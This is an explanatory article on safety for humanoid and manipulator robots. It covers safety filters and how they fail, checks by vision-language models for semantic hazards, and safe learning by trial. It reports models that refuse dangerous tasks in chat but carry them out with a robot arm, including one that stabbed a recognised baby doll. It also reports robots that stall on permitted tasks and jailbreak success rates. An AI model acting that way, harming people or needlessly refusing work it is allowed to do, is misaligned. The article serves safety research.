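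The filter's position also matters, because many humanoids use a second learned policy to turn a desired pose into joint commands. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes adding filters before and after that policy without retraining it. A filter before the policy corrects the desired pose, but the policy may not follow the correction exactly. A filter after it controls what the joints receive, but can interfere with balance. The framework's tests, in simulation and on hardware, included constraints on stability as well as collisions.

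*Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) instead trains a network to make the corrections. On a Digit V3 humanoid, the network adjusted commands near obstacles using two depth cameras on the robot's body, which removes the need for a headset. But this replaces the small, checkable program with another neural network, so it should assist a simpler filter rather than replace it.

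### Hazards without a formula

The point at which a stack of boxes will topple is harder to write as an equation than a distance is. Nakamura and colleagues developed a filter that learns such hazards from camera images, and tested whether it could stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles.

They recorded 1,300 attempts at handling the bag, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled sweets. They used these recordings to train a world model that predicts a compressed version of what the cameras would see after each action. People marked the images that showed a spill, and a second network learned to recognise spills from those labels. The team then applied the reachability condition inside the world model, so they could train the filter to avoid spills without causing more real ones.

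The reachability estimate lets a filter react before the failure is visible. In a simulated task with blocks, it flagged a failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the recogniser flagged it only at step 28, when they had fallen.

On the real arm, the team used a deliberately poor policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy.

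The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. It recognised the bags reasonably well but predicted their movement poorly. A warehouse robot could make the same mistake with a carton that looks familiar but contains liquid.

This approach gives up the formal guarantee. The world model, the recogniser and the estimate of $V$ can each be wrong, and nobody yet knows how their errors combine. Even a perfect calculation would cover only the world as the model represents it. The filter also has to learn from examples of failure. Spilling sweets 150 times is harmless, but nobody can collect 150 examples of a rack falling on a cleaner, so the maker would have to rely on dummies and simulation. It would be sensible to run a learned filter first and an equation-based one second, so that an error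 in the learned filter can't override the limits on distance and speed.

### How filters fail, and the signs in the logs

The program that checks $h$ may be short enough to verify, but the distance it uses often comes from a neural network that detects people. If that network misses the cleaner, the filter acts correctly for an empty aisle and its log looks normal until the person is detected at close range. A robot walking at 2 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s can close the gap between them by only about 7 cm in 20 ms, so if the recorded distance drops by half a metre in that time, the sensors had been missing somebody. An unexpected force in a joint while $h$ is still positive is a worse sign of the same fault.

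If the filter uses a wrong figure for mass or friction, the robot can brake less strongly than the filter calculates. For example, if dust on the floor cuts the braking limit from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1 m, which uses up two-thirds of the half-metre clearance. The log will repeatedly show the robot slowing less than the filter commanded. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a barrier filter that allows for such errors, tested on a humanoid with 33 joints. Filters of this type give a weaker guarantee. The robot may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

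Delay has a similar effect. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the commanded position never came closer than 50 mm to the wrong switch, but the arm lagged slightly and came within 49.04 mm of it. That is harmless with a slow arm and a fixed switch. When a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 3.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 36 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second. The log should therefore record the age of every sensor reading and every control cycle that finishes late. Liu and colleagues counted 461 cycles that exceeded their 20 ms limit, including one that took 37 ms.

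A filter can also freeze the robot. In the same trial, the arm held still 158 times, nearly always for no more than two cycles, but one hold lasted 61 seconds and ended only when the operator intervened. The tool had moved past the edge of the wrong switch, where the filter's geometry no longer worked, and because the arm was still, nothing changed that could release it. In a warehouse at night, a robot might hold a box out over the aisle for hours. A timer should hand control to the fallback controller after a few seconds, or immediately if the robot is in mid-stride. A freeze appears in the log as a long run of identical commands.

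Conflicting rules show up as cycles in which the solver finds no solution or the filter has to relax a constraint. The log should record which constraint the filter relaxed and by how much. Relaxing a rule that protects the rack, even fairly often, may do little harm, but the maker should investigate every case in which the filter relaxed a rule that protects a person.

For a robot that learns, the most useful figure may be the share of the policy's commands that the filter changes. If an update raises that share from 2% to 9% in the same aisle, the policy is proposing dangerous movements more often, even if the filter has caught all of them so far. The warehouse robot's habit of swinging boxes over the aisle would raise the share on nights when the sensors detected people in time. Comparisons need matching conditions, though, because in Liu and colleagues' trial the filter changed 8% of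 commands from one standing position and 27% from another, with the same robot and task. A policy that trains with the filter on may also come to rely on it, and would then be more dangerous than its record suggests if a sensor fails.

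## Recognising dangers other than collisions

A safety filter that checks distances and speeds would let the warehouse robot set a box down gently in front of a fire door. Nothing hits anyone and $h$ stays positive, but the box could trap people in a fire. The same filter would allow the robot to leave a hot pan within a child's reach or put bleach down beside food. Researchers call these semantic hazards because they depend on what objects are and what people use them for, as well as where the objects are.

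Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a glass pitcher without touching it. The robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the pitcher's handle, and the cord drags the pitcher off the table. Some hazards are invisible to a camera. A glass hot enough to burn can look like a cold one, and a folded cloth can hide wet paint from the previous job.

Somebody on a day shift would probably notice the box by the door and move it, but at night the robot has to notice it, or at least be unsure enough to ask a remote supervisor.

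### From an instruction to an open gripper

Suppose the night manager tells the robot to stack the boxes from one pallet at the end of the aisle, forgetting the fire door there. The robot's maker can give it several chances to catch the mistake.

One safeguard is a list of written rules, or robot constitution, which the maker puts before every request to the model. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind used models to write such rules. They started with ordinary images of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited it into the picture. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, and rules to stop a robot from following the unsafe ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw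 at any living being.

The team also had a model look for situations where a rule gives the wrong answer and amend the rule to cover them. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. In the fire door example, a rule about keeping exits clear helps only if the model identifies the end of the aisle as an exit, which the manager didn't mention.

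Makers also train this judgement into the model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on DeepMind's first models of that name, describes extra training on questions about whether an action is safe in a given scene. A trained model may recognise hazards that no written rule covers, but a warehouse manager can't read or edit what it has learned the way they could a constitution.

A second model can review the first model's plans. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at three points, called gates. At each gate, a fast reviewing model uses the camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold.

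The first gate reviews the manager's instruction. The robot is still at the pallet, with the fire door 20 m away and out of sight, so the gate will probably let the job start. The planning model then proposes one action at a time, and the second gate reviews each action before it begins. When the model proposes putting the box down at the end of the aisle, the images show the fire door, so the gate should refuse. The model might then choose an empty bay beside the rack. The third gate pauses the robot just before its gripper opens, because the scene may have changed since the second check, for example if somebody has put a hand in the bay.

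Finally, engineers can turn a rule into a constraint that an ordinary program checks. They often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and in what order. The rule for the exit would be

$$\square(\text{Released} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{InExitZone}),$$

which means that, at all times, if the robot has released a box, the box is not in the exit zone. If the installer has marked that zone on the robot's map, no model needs to recognise the door.

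Other systems derive the constraint from what the robot sees. Tsai and colleagues' CORE, for example, infers rules from camera images and turns them into boundaries that the robot may not cross. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Compiling a rule therefore makes enforcement dependable, but the robot can still enforce the wrong rule.

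### What models say about a scene

The best-known test of this judgement is DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues released with their constitutions. In it, a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. One part draws on reports from American hospital emergency departments, so it covers ordinary accidents, such as those caused by slicing carrots without the guard.

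At best, judgements made with a generated constitution matched the human labels 84.3% of the time and were wrong on about one instruction in six. Automatic amendment raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. These scores count missed dangers and false alarms together, although the two have very different consequences in a warehouse.

Models can also answer many of the questions in the automatically generated image set without the picture, so the team added 159 instructions for which the picture matters, such as putting a finger under an object. These are closer to the warehouse case, where "put it down here" is harmless in most places and dangerous in a few.

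DeepMind has since extended the benchmark. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which better covers rare injuries and adds video and questions about physical constraints. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure.

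Hostile instructions have led robots to break their rules, and in November 2026 DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak to measure how well models resist such instructions. Reports of the results differ. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says that Gemini 4 Argon, the model that supervises the newest Gemini robots, resisted 99.5% of attacks and its predecessor 82%. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. A rate of 98.8% would still mean 18 successful attacks among the test's 1,500 prompts.

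### What robots do

A model that recognises a danger in conversation may still cause it when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same five dangerous tasks, first in text and then through a two-armed robot. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium battery pack in water.

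The models refused 73% of the text requests from users. When they controlled the gripper positions of a simulated robot, they refused only 19%, and giving them a list of the objects made almost no difference. Six models controlled the gripper positions of a real robot in 612 trials and refused 18%. Three of them also controlled its joints directly in another 252 trials and refused 41%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always refused in text but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

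The models most often misidentified an object, but sometimes they identified it and didn't work out what would happen. In 174 runs on the real robot, models went along with the burner task and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a baby doll and stabbed it anyway.

Only 12 of the 214 refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the robot could already have seen the warning sign in its first image. The models seem to check for danger at the start and rarely again, so the warehouse robot may miss the fire door, which it can't see until it has walked down the aisle. The study has only five tasks, each with one wording, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but the gap between text and action is too large to dismiss for that reason.

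LEASH was designed to keep checking for danger. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and on 13 tasks with a real robot arm, each run once. Some instructions were harmful in themselves. Others were reasonable but needed care, such as moving a cup past a laptop. In some tasks the danger appeared midway, as when a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. The table shows the percentage of runs that the team judged harmful. They counted potential harm too, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

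| Planning model | Simulation, no review | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, no review | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

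Review helped every model and added only about four seconds to runs that took about four minutes. But 13 harmless runs show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 21% of such runs would cause harm. GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless simulated runs reduce that upper limit to about 1.1%, assuming that three attempts at the same task are independent.

Some of the remaining harm came from clumsy movement, which reviewing plans can't fix. The third gate covers only opening the gripper and pouring. The planner and the gates use the same safety rules, so if those rules omit fire exits, both may miss a mistake involving them.

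Caution can also keep a robot from doing its job. On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand someone a small knife. Many runs ended with the robot doing little or nothing. Inaction is a good outcome when a knife is involved, but a warehouse robot that stops whenever it sees a person could be left standing in the aisle holding a box.

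A task can also go wrong in the middle and still end well. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote ten temporal-logic rules covering eight kinds of hazard. One is

$$\square(\text{ObjReleased} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{Settled}),$$

which means that everything the robot releases must eventually come to rest. Another forbids touching clean things after raw food until the robot has dealt with the contamination. A program converts each rule into a small state machine that follows the robot's movements step by step. If the robot breaks a rule and then recovers, the monitor resets, so it can count repeated violations in one run.

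The team tested seven robot models on 90 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, with 50 runs per task. They divided the number of rule violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that a robot wouldn't look safe merely because it did very little. On the simpler tabletop tasks, models that succeeded more often were also safer. On the kitchen tasks, models that succeeded more often tended to be less safe, though with only five models this could be due to chance.

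Rule violations also occurred in successful runs. In plating and serving tasks, these runs had about 10 violations per 100 occasions, compared with about 6 across all runs. A maker who counts only finished jobs would miss these violations. The violation rate also rose with the length of the kitchen tasks, from about 3 per 100 occasions in the shortest to about 7.5 in the longest. A job with 40 such occasions would have about one violation at the lower rate and three at the higher rate.

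SafeManip's monitors get exact positions and contacts from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors, and Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how much less reliable that would make the monitors.

In the newest Gemini results, Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 increased safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 43% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%. They also measure how well a robot works around people and objects, which is a different skill from recognising that a door must stay clear.

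### The dispute over common sense

The case for relying on large models is that nobody can list these hazards in advance. Zhu and colleagues point out that traditional methods handle only dangers that engineers have expressed as limits on the robot's state. An engineer writing rules for the aisle might remember the fire door but forget the electrical panel, while a model trained on vast amounts of text and images may identify both as places to keep clear.

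Safety engineers object that a component with no known failure rate can't serve as a safety function. A benchmark score doesn't provide that rate. Suppose the warehouse robot moves 40 boxes an hour, one in 1,000 presents a semantic hazard, and the model misses one hazard in 100, which is about the best that LEASH's simulated results could support. The robot then meets a hazard every 25 hours and misses one every 2,500 hours. Even SIL 1, the lowest grade, requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, so the model would fail 40 times too often.

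The failure rate also changes with conditions. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports tests by Robocurve, where several of Sun and Leet's co-authors work. Robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when researchers blurred the camera images. A dusty lens might have a similar effect in a warehouse.

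DeepMind is cautious about this. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the company's reasoning model from July 2026, can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. But *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the detection of people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. Sermanet and colleagues also say their constitutions are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

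Defenders of these models can reply that the models add protection on top of a fixed physical layer. The model can block an action or slow the robot down, but it can't raise a speed limit or switch off a sensor. If it fails to recognise a child, the robot still has to obey its limits on force and distance. The maker calculates failure rates as if the model weren't there, so any danger it catches is additional protection.

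This reply is convincing for collisions but weaker for the fire door, because no limit on force or speed protects people from a blocked exit. If the company stops sending someone to check the exits because the robot is supposed to keep them clear, it is in practice relying on the model as a safety function, however the law classifies it. It would be better to turn known semantic hazards into simple constraints wherever possible, so that the model's common sense is needed only for dangers that nobody thought of. For example, the installer can mark exits and electrical panels on the map, the robot can refuse boxes labelled as containing chemicals, and staff can keep open drums out of the aisle.

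A refusal also has to leave the robot in a safe state. In a test by Tsai and colleagues, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, but tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees. The warehouse robot should likewise put its box down somewhere safe before it abandons a job. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. Its commands therefore arrive with a delay, so urgent reactions have to come from a faster system on the robot.

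Missed semantic hazards are hard to find afterwards, because the robot will have logged only an ordinary box in an ordinary place. Staff can test for them by planting harmless imitations, such as an empty drum with a chemical label, and recording whether the robot reacts. The robot would have to pass about 300 of these tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it overlooks fewer than 1 in 100. At one test a night, that would take most of a year, and updating the model partway through would weaken the earlier results.

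## Letting a robot practise without hurting anyone

A robot that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and a mistake by the warehouse robot may mean dropping a 15 kg box or falling over. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts also require equipment and people's time to supervise and reset the scene, and that a failed attempt can leave a robot unable to continue. Even ordinary testing can be hazardous. A Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*.

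Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them while keeping any harm within a stated limit. How well this protects people depends on how engineers state the limit.

### Limits on average and limits at every step

In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers score each step of the robot's work twice, with a reward $r_t$ for progress and a cost $c_t$ for harm. They then look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

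$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many nights and $d$ is the harm budget for one night.

A limit on average harm can still allow serious injuries. Suppose a bump counts as 1 point, a broken bone counts as 1,000, and the limit is an average of 1 point a night. A policy that bumps somebody once a night meets the limit, but so does one that never bumps anyone and breaks a bone once every 1,000 nights. A fleet of 1,000 robots with the second policy would break about one bone a night.

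The harm budget also usually applies only to the finished policy, not to the practice that produces it. A common training method maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$, the reward minus the weighted harm, and raises the weight $\lambda$ while the harm is over budget. The robot therefore has to exceed the budget before the penalty grows large enough to restrain it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an aisle shared with people.

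A stricter rule limits the harm, or the chance of harm, at every step. This protects each person the robot meets, but it slows learning because the robot must approach the limit without crossing it. If the warehouse robot may raise its walking speed by 0.05 m/s after every ten uneventful trials, it needs 200 trials to get from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. An unrestricted robot could try 1.5 m/s immediately, but it might fall on the first attempt.

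Nguyen and colleagues constrain the robot to be in an admissible state after every update. Their objective also penalises losing existing skills and changing the robot faster than anyone can verify the changes. This guards against the robot keeping a bad lesson, but someone could still get hurt during the trials between updates.

### An hour of falling over

A robot can learn a lot from real practice alone. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) put a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, on its back, and it learned to walk without a simulator or any examples. They trained a world model on the robot's experience and trained the policy mostly on sequences that the model generated.

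The A1 rolled off its back within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. The team then repeatedly knocked it over with a large pole, and in 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. The training curve shows that the robot fell onto its back several times. The team protected the motors by filtering out jerky commands, and moved the robot whenever it reached the end of the training area.

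Wu and colleagues had two robot arms learn to move objects between bins. One reached 2.5 objects a minute within 8 hours. A slower, cheaper arm reached 3.1 in 10 hours, about as fast as when a person steered it. The cheaper arm had trained after dark, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose and cast sharp shadows. It took about 5 hours to recover. Wu and colleagues also warn that many hours of practice wear out the hardware.

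These experiments show that learning on hardware is feasible, but a 70 kg robot can't safely fall over repeatedly for an hour. A robot 0.56 m tall that weighs 3.4 kg releases about 9 J when it topples, by the same calculation that gave 580 J for the warehouse robot. More recent work reduces the danger by changing what or where the robot practises.

### Small corrections to a fixed policy

One approach freezes a policy that already works some of the time and trains a second, smaller network to correct it. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, call their version ResFiT. At each step the robot carries out

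$$a = a_{\text{fixed}} + a_{\text{correction}},$$

and engineers limit the size of the correction.

The team tried it on Vega, a humanoid upper body on wheels with two five-fingered hands and 29 controlled joints. The fixed policy had learned from about 1,000 human demonstrations, but it picked up a small woolly ball and put it in a box in only 14% of attempts. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of movement, the corrected policy succeeded 64% of the time. On a harder task, passing a soft package from one hand to the other, success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes.

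Force sensors in the wrists enforced safety limits, and software kept the robot from hitting itself. The fixed policy seems to have helped too, since Ankile and colleagues found that policies trained without one became faster but too aggressive for use in the real world. However, a fixed policy also prevents the robot from discovering a fundamentally different way of doing the task.

Keeping each correction small gives less protection than it appears to. If the warehouse robot's arm is 0.7 m long and the correction can turn the shoulder by up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) either way, the correction moves the hand by up to 3.5 cm. But a correction that flips from one extreme to the other in a twentieth of a second commands the hand to move at 1.4 m/s, nearly three times the contact-safe speed for an arm holding the box. The fixed policy also reacts to wherever the hand ends up, so small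 corrections can lead it into movements that nobody has tested. The robot therefore needs separate limits on speed and position.

### A second robot as a safety harness

Walking is harder to practise this way, because a small error can cause a fall. Laboratories often hang humanoids from a fixed frame, but this restricts where they can go and drags on them as they move. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the frame with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 0.56 m, 3.4 kg humanoid that walks on a treadmill. The arm measures the forces on the ropes and follows ToddlerBot's sideways and forward movements. If ToddlerBot leans too far or pulls too hard, the arm lifts it and training starts again.

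ToddlerBot started with a walking policy trained in simulation. The team kept that network frozen and adjusted only a short list of numbers representing the physics of the robot's surroundings. After 20 minutes of real practice, its walking speed had doubled. In a test at 0.15 m/s, the vertical force on the arm was about 1 N (roughly 3% of the robot's weight), compared with 3.7 N (11%) without the extra training. In another experiment, the robot hung from the arm and learned to swing itself back and forth within 15 minutes, without any simulation.

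The arm's height also affected what the robot learned. Hu and colleagues normally lowered the arm by 2 cm during training, so that the robot gradually had to carry its own weight. When they kept the arm high throughout, training scores rose quickly because the policy relied on the support, then dropped sharply when they lowered the arm for the test. The robot fell often and learned more slowly when they kept the arm low from the start.

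The team chose a light robot partly so that it could train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. Their arm can't hold a full-size humanoid, so they suggest using an industrial arm or a crane for one. This equipment would have to be strong, because if the warehouse robot drops 30 cm and the ropes stop it over the next 10 cm, they have to pull with an average force of about 2,700 N, four times the robot's weight. A crane that moves with the robot is also another powerful machine that people must be kept away from, so this practice belongs in a closed hall at the maker's site.

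### Practising in a copy of the scene

Falls in a simulator hurt nobody, and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. But a policy that works in the simulator may fail in the real building. *TTT-Parkour* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by copying the place where the robot is about to work into the simulator.

A person scans the obstacles with a handheld depth camera, and software turns the scan into a simulated scene in just over 2 minutes. Then 4,096 simulated Unitree G1 robots practise in that scene, starting from an existing walking policy that took 5 days to train on varied artificial terrain. For most of the obstacle courses tested, scanning and training together took about 10 minutes. The real robot then uses the new policy without further training.

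In simulation, the retrained policies succeeded on more than 99% of attempts on each of the 13 courses. On the real robot, they usually succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the original policy failed every time on most of the hard courses. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to real obstacles wobbling or shifting underfoot, unlike the rigid ones in simulation. They made only five real attempts per course, so even five successes show with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than 45% of the time on that course.

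The quality of the copy made a large difference. On four courses where the team compared methods, policies trained on the depth-camera scan succeeded in 80% to 100% of real attempts. Policies trained on hand-built models succeeded in only 20% to 40%, apparently because the models were too perfect.

A scan of the warehouse robot's aisle would record the racks, the floor and any pallet left out that evening, but not the cleaner, who arrives later. The maker therefore has to add simulated people. If they always step aside, a policy trained around them may move the robot as though real people will too. The new policy may also have lost older skills. Zhu and colleagues found that their specialised policies transferred poorly to unrelated terrain.

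The safest way to train a robot is to do as much as possible in simulation first and leave only small corrections for practice on the real robot. That practice should take place in a locked aisle, with the robot's usual limits on force and speed still active. The robot shouldn't learn by trial and error in an aisle that people use, even if it meets someone there only ten times a night.

### Trying only what is probably safe

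Even in a locked aisle, a robot can damage racks or itself, so it helps to choose each trial carefully. One family of methods makes the robot more cautious when the outcome of a trial is less certain. These methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near settings the robot has already tried and grows with distance from them.

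In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable. In the version that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, flew on a small drone, the rule is

$$\mu(a) - 2\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min},$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the predicted result of setting $a$, $\sigma(a)$ is its standard deviation and $J_{\min}$ is the worst acceptable result. Among the settings that pass, the algorithm tries the one it is least certain about, provided that this could reveal a better setting or show that more settings are safe.

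Suppose the warehouse robot is learning how fast it can swing a box in an empty, locked aisle. The box must stay at least 5 cm from the aisle's marked edge, and faster swings bring it closer to that edge. Before a trial at 0.80 m/s, the robot's engineers expect a clearance of about 10 cm at any speed, with a standard deviation of 6 cm. They also assume that the clearances at two speeds $\Delta$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-\Delta^2/2\ell^2}$, with $\ell = 0.1$ m/s. In the trial, the robot measures a clearance of 16 cm. The table gives the resulting predictions of clearance in centimetres, with the pessimistic values in brackets.

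| Speed | After trying 0.80 m/s | After also trying 0.85 m/s | After also trying 0.90 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m/s | 15.3 (9.7) | measured: 13 | measured: 13 |
| 0.90 m/s | 13.6 (4.1) | 10.0 (6.5) | measured: 9 |
| 0.95 m/s | 11.9 (0.6) | 8.6 (0.7) | 6.4 (3.9) |

At first the robot may try 0.85 m/s but not 0.90 m/s, where the pessimistic estimate of the clearance is only 4.1 cm. The trial at 0.85 m/s gives a smaller clearance than predicted, but it reduces the uncertainty enough to permit 0.90 m/s. The robot still may not try 0.95 m/s, although the most likely clearance there is acceptable.

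Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to tune two settings that controlled how the drone moved to a new position 1 m away. The algorithm chose 30 experiments from 10,000 possible combinations, and the drone's performance never fell below the safety threshold. An ordinary search would have begun with a combination that made the drone unstable. But the experiment had only two settings, while a policy's neural network can have millions. The threshold was also a minimum for how well the drone flew, so protecting people nearby would require a separate one.

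With a margin of two standard deviations, there is about a 2.3% chance that the true result is worse than the pessimistic estimate. If 30 independent trials were all run exactly at the limit, there would be an even chance that at least one was unsafe. These figures assume that the model is right about how sharply results can change from one setting to the next. If the engineers had chosen $\ell = 0.2$ m/s, the pessimistic clearance at 0.95 m/s would have been 6.7 cm after the first trial. The robot could then have jumped to that speed, which is still too fast under the more careful calculation after three trials.

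*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this kind of smoothness limit from what they realistically know beforehand. A limit that is too optimistic easily leads to unsafe trials, and one that is too cautious can leave the algorithm stuck where it started. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods that rely on such a limit in practice.

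Two papers offer partial remedies. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates the limit from data as it runs, with a statistical guarantee. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead lets engineers choose how often trials may break the safety rule, and keeps to that rate even if the model is wrong. This is more suitable when breaking the rule means dropping a carton than when it means injuring someone. In the paper's experiments, one setting allowed 30% of trials to break the rule.

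### Barriers learned from data

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe set, but engineers have to supply the function. If they can't write a formula for it, they can train a neural network on examples of safe and unsafe states. The network should give positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. In every safe state, the robot must also have at least one command that obeys the limit.

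Training can test these conditions only at the states in the data, and a humanoid has too many possible states to cover. A learned barrier can therefore be wrong in a gap between examples, causing the filter that relies on it to let a dangerous movement through. A learned barrier is a reasonable way to steer practice in simulation but shouldn't be the only protection for a person.

### Putting the barrier into training

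In Yang, Werner and colleagues' *CBF-RL* (2025), engineers write the barrier by hand and use it to train the policy. During simulated practice, a filter corrects every command that breaks the barrier rule, and the policy loses reward for each correction.

Suppose a simulated robot has 0.5 m to spare before an obstacle, and the rule limits its approach speed to 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.2 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. The policy loses 0.7 points for exceeding the limit by 0.7 m/s. It loses another 0.86 points because its proposal was so far from the corrected command, though this second penalty is capped at 1 point. The simulated robot avoids the collision, and the policy still learns that its proposal was bad.

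Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simple task in which a simulated disc had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The table shows how often the disc succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
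| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained without a penalty looks almost perfect with the filter on, but with the filter off it does worse than a policy that never had a filter. The filter had prevented every collision during practice, so the policy had no reason to learn to avoid them. The maker can check for this dependence by running each new policy in simulation with the filter off.

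In this task, both policies that trained with the filter improved faster than those that trained without it, presumably because they wasted fewer attempts on collisions. But Yang and colleagues warn that filtering can restrict exploration so much that a humanoid never finds new or more efficient movements. How much a filter slows learning therefore seems to depend on whether good solutions lie near the limit it enforces.

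The team then trained policies for a real G1 using both the filter and the penalty, and ran them without the filter. The robot slowed and steered around obstacles even when it was commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 cm high without using a camera, but with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations, and the team reported no success rates or tests around moving people.

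Yang and colleagues present the lack of a filter as an advantage, because noisy sensors make filters hard to run on a real robot. That is a fair argument for a robot climbing stairs alone. Near people, the 92.7% result is a reason to keep the filter, since switching it off raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 runs.

### People who reset the scene and step in

Much of this practice depends on a person standing by. In the ResFiT experiments, an operator marked attempts as successes or failures, or let them time out, and then put the objects back. If each reset takes 20 seconds, the 343 package attempts need almost two hours of resetting as well as 76 minutes of robot movement. At that rate, a warehouse that taught its robot ten such tasks a week would need someone for about 32 hours a week. Ankile and colleagues say that robots can't improve on their own without automatic resets, a way to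 detect success and better safety measures.

An operator can also take over when a movement looks dangerous, if there is time. A half-second reaction is too slow to stop a fast swing, so the robot has to practise slowly or keep well away from anything it could damage. Watching hundreds of nearly identical attempts is also dull, so the operator may have stopped paying attention by the time a dangerous one comes.

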